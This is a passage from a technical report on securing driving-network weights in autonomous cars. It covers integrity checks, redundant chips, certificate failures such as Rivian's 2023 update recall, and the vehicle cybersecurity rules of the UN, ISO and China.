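With one MAC for the whole network, a failed check doesn't show where the error is, so the chip has to reload everything and start again. This takes longer than the 0.73 seconds in the steering example. If the computer keeps a spare copy of the weights in DRAM, it can switch to that copy and finish after 160 milliseconds. The spare copy needs its own MAC and another 2 GB of memory.

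In this example the decision and the result of the check arrive together, so waiting for the check adds almost no delay when the weights are intact. But some networks produce useful results earlier. Suppose an early layer detects a pedestrian after 30 milliseconds, which is 50 milliseconds before the check is complete. If the car waits for the check before braking, it travels another 1.5 metres, and a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of the pedestrian would hit them at 18 km/h.

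If the car brakes immediately and the report turns out to be false, the car slows by at most 1.4 km/h before the check fails. The designer can therefore let the car brake on unverified output but make it wait for the check before it accelerates or changes lanes. This rule would be dangerous if a failed check left the brakes on, because the car could stop in front of a lorry.

Late verification is less of a problem for networks like Alpamayo, whose language part rereads its weights for every word fragment. A single MAC could therefore give a result after each fragment, well before the path is ready.

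### Spare computers and shared keys

In DriveOS 7.0, the safety microcontroller's firmware can manage two Thor chips. If the connection between the chips fails and recovers, they can resume exchanging data without restarting. DriveOS can also send camera images from one chip to another. A backup chip should not rely on this as its only source of images, because it would lose them if the main chip failed.

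NVIDIA (2025) described another kind of redundancy, in which the Thor chip runs an end-to-end driving network and a separate "safety stack" in parallel. This can help when the network misjudges the road, but not when a failed check stops the chip, because both run on it.

When Tesla presented Hardware 3 in 2019, it said that the computer's two chips each produced a plan and compared the two before the car acted. If the plans differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. A MAC can identify the faulty chip if it shows that one chip's weights have changed.

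But two computers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Let p be the chance that a computer fails in a given hour, and β the share of failures that hit both at once. The chance of losing both in the same hour is roughly:

p² + βp

If p is one in 100,000 and β is zero, the chance is one in 10 billion. If only 1 percent of failures have a shared cause, the chance is about one in 10 million, a thousand times higher.

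Problems with certificates and keys can make both chips fail at once. If both chips use a certificate that expires at midnight, both reject it at midnight. Both can also fail if a faulty clock jumps ahead to 2050, if the carmaker revokes the wrong key, or if its server sends them a weight package that they can't decrypt.

Mobile networks have had this problem. In December 2018, millions of phones in Britain lost their data connection for most of a day, and the equipment maker Ericsson blamed an expired certificate in its software. Spare machines don't help if they run the same software with the same certificate.

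A carmaker can update the main and backup chips one at a time, waiting until the first has worked for a few trips before updating the second. It can also give the backup a different key and a certificate that expires later. But if either chip can drive the car alone, an attacker may need to steal only one of the two keys. The carmaker can limit the damage by allowing the backup's software only to stop the car, and by having the brake and steering controllers enforce that restriction.

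### When protection causes the failure

On 13 November 2023, the electric carmaker Rivian released a software update that left owners with blank screens. InsideEVs quotes Rivian's explanation that "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates was sent out". Rivian noticed the problem and cancelled the update within two hours, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it.

According to Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023), the fault could make the windscreen defroster and its controls unavailable while the car was moving, so the company treated it as a safety defect. It released a corrected update on 15 November, and all the vehicles had it by 19 November. Rivian knew of no crashes or injuries.

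Rivian at first expected some repairs to require a workshop visit, but 404 Media later corrected its report to say that none were needed. The cars could still receive an update while their screens were blank, so the fault had not affected the update system. If the wrong certificates had also blocked updates, Rivian would have had to repair 1,463 cars by hand.

It isn't certain that a certificate check blanked the screens, because Rivian's statement also mentions the wrong build. The recall report gives no cause, so anyone using recall reports to count failures caused by security measures would miss this one.

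Similarly, in late 2025, hundreds of parked Porsches in Russia would not start after their factory-fitted anti-theft units lost a satellite connection, according to the dealer group Rolf. These units are meant to stop thieves who block the signal, so they can't simply let the car start whenever the signal disappears.

Neither case involved a driving network or stopped a moving car, but they show that ordinary mistakes and lost connections can disable many cars at once. A carmaker can limit how many cars a mistake reaches by sending each update to a few hundred first. Rivian's error reached fewer than 1,500 cars because the company reacted quickly and owners had to choose to install the update.

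### What the rules require

None of the main international rules requires carmakers to encrypt a driving network's weights, and none seems to require a hardware module for keys.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (as amended up to January 2025) applies in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. It requires carmakers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take proportionate measures and test them. Carmakers also need a certificate, valid for at most three years, for their cybersecurity management system.

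The regulation lists theft of proprietary software as a threat and requires access control to counter it. For keys, it requires "security controls" and mentions hardware security modules only as an example. Cryptographic modules must follow agreed standards, or the carmaker must justify the exception. *HSM Evolution in Automotive* (Li, 2025) describes hardware modules as "recommended" by both this regulation and its Chinese counterpart. Li's employer, Uni-Sentry, supplies software for such modules and would have good reason to call them compulsory if they were.

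Regulation 155 requires a car to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, but it does not specify what the car should do when verification fails. It also requires measures to detect and recover from attacks that overload a vehicle's systems. Carmakers must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that their protection still works. The regulation does not explicitly require them to report how often their protection disables a car by mistake.

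UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates. If an update fails or the car cannot complete it, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A car that rejects old software therefore needs a backup version that it will still accept.

Two international standards provide some of the engineering detail. ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard for risk assessments and does not prescribe a particular technology. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes it as a close match for Regulation 155. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including poor performance, design errors and random hardware faults in AI components. A carmaker could use it to decide how a network should respond to a flipped bit,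 but it does not require encryption.

China's counterpart to UN Regulation 155 is GB 44495-2024, the Standardization Administration of China's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024). It took effect in January 2026. Under an amendment made that month, it applies to new types of passenger and goods vehicles whose makers seek approval on or after 1 July 2026. Carmakers must use published, effective cryptographic algorithms. As under the UN regulation, they must also use cryptographic modules that follow a recognized standard or explain why they don't.

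Inspectors may ask for more than the standard's wording suggests. In *商用密码上车应用政策标准与合规应对*, a presentation from the Chinese test body CATARC, Bao (2025) describes a draft guide to the standard. The guide calls for test reports or certificates for the cryptographic modules in core components, including driver-assistance systems. Bao also says that under China's software-update standard, testers alter update packages, try to install them, and check the result and the log.

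These requirements may soon become stricter. USITO (2026), a trade association, reports that China's industry ministry released a draft mandatory standard on vehicle cryptography on 21 August 2026, with comments due by 20 October. Draft guides on automotive AI security, which would not be mandatory, are open for comment until 10 December. China has also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. TechNode reports that this standard will take effect on 1 July 2027.

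A supplier's certificate may cover less than its name suggests. NVIDIA's ISO 21434 certificate, from the testing company TÜV SÜD, covers its processes for engineering chips, platforms and software. It does not certify that a Thor board is secure against weight extraction. In January 2025, NVIDIA said that DriveOS 6.0 met the strictest level of ISO 26262, though the certificate had not yet been issued. Thor uses the next version, DriveOS 7.0, and ISO 26262 covers accidental faults rather than attacks.

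### Crashes caused and crashes prevented

The camera example gives a rough idea of the harm that the fourth premise of the safety argument weighs against the benefits of protection. With the three-frame rule, a million cars had about one false alarm a day. If each false alarm led to a stop, and one stop in a thousand caused a crash, false alarms would cause about one crash every 1,000 days across the fleet. Protection would only have to prevent more crashes than that to be worthwhile.

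A fault in a shared certificate could do far more harm. If each of the million cars drives for an hour a day, about 42,000 are on the road at any moment. If the certificate expired and all those cars made an emergency stop, the same assumption gives 42 crashes at once, as many as the false camera alarms would cause in 115 years.

Carmakers can avoid most of this danger by checking expiry dates only when a car is parked, and by letting a car finish its trip with the certificates it had at the start. A stolen certificate would then work for up to a few hours longer, which seems a minor drawback. They can also send updates to small groups of cars first and give the backup computer separate keys.

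An intruder who used a stolen signing key to install harmful weights across the fleet could endanger the same 42,000 cars, and preventing one such attack could outweigh decades of false alarms. The fourth premise is therefore plausible if a car can lose any one key, camera or computer and still stop safely, but doubtful if the car simply shuts down whenever a check fails.
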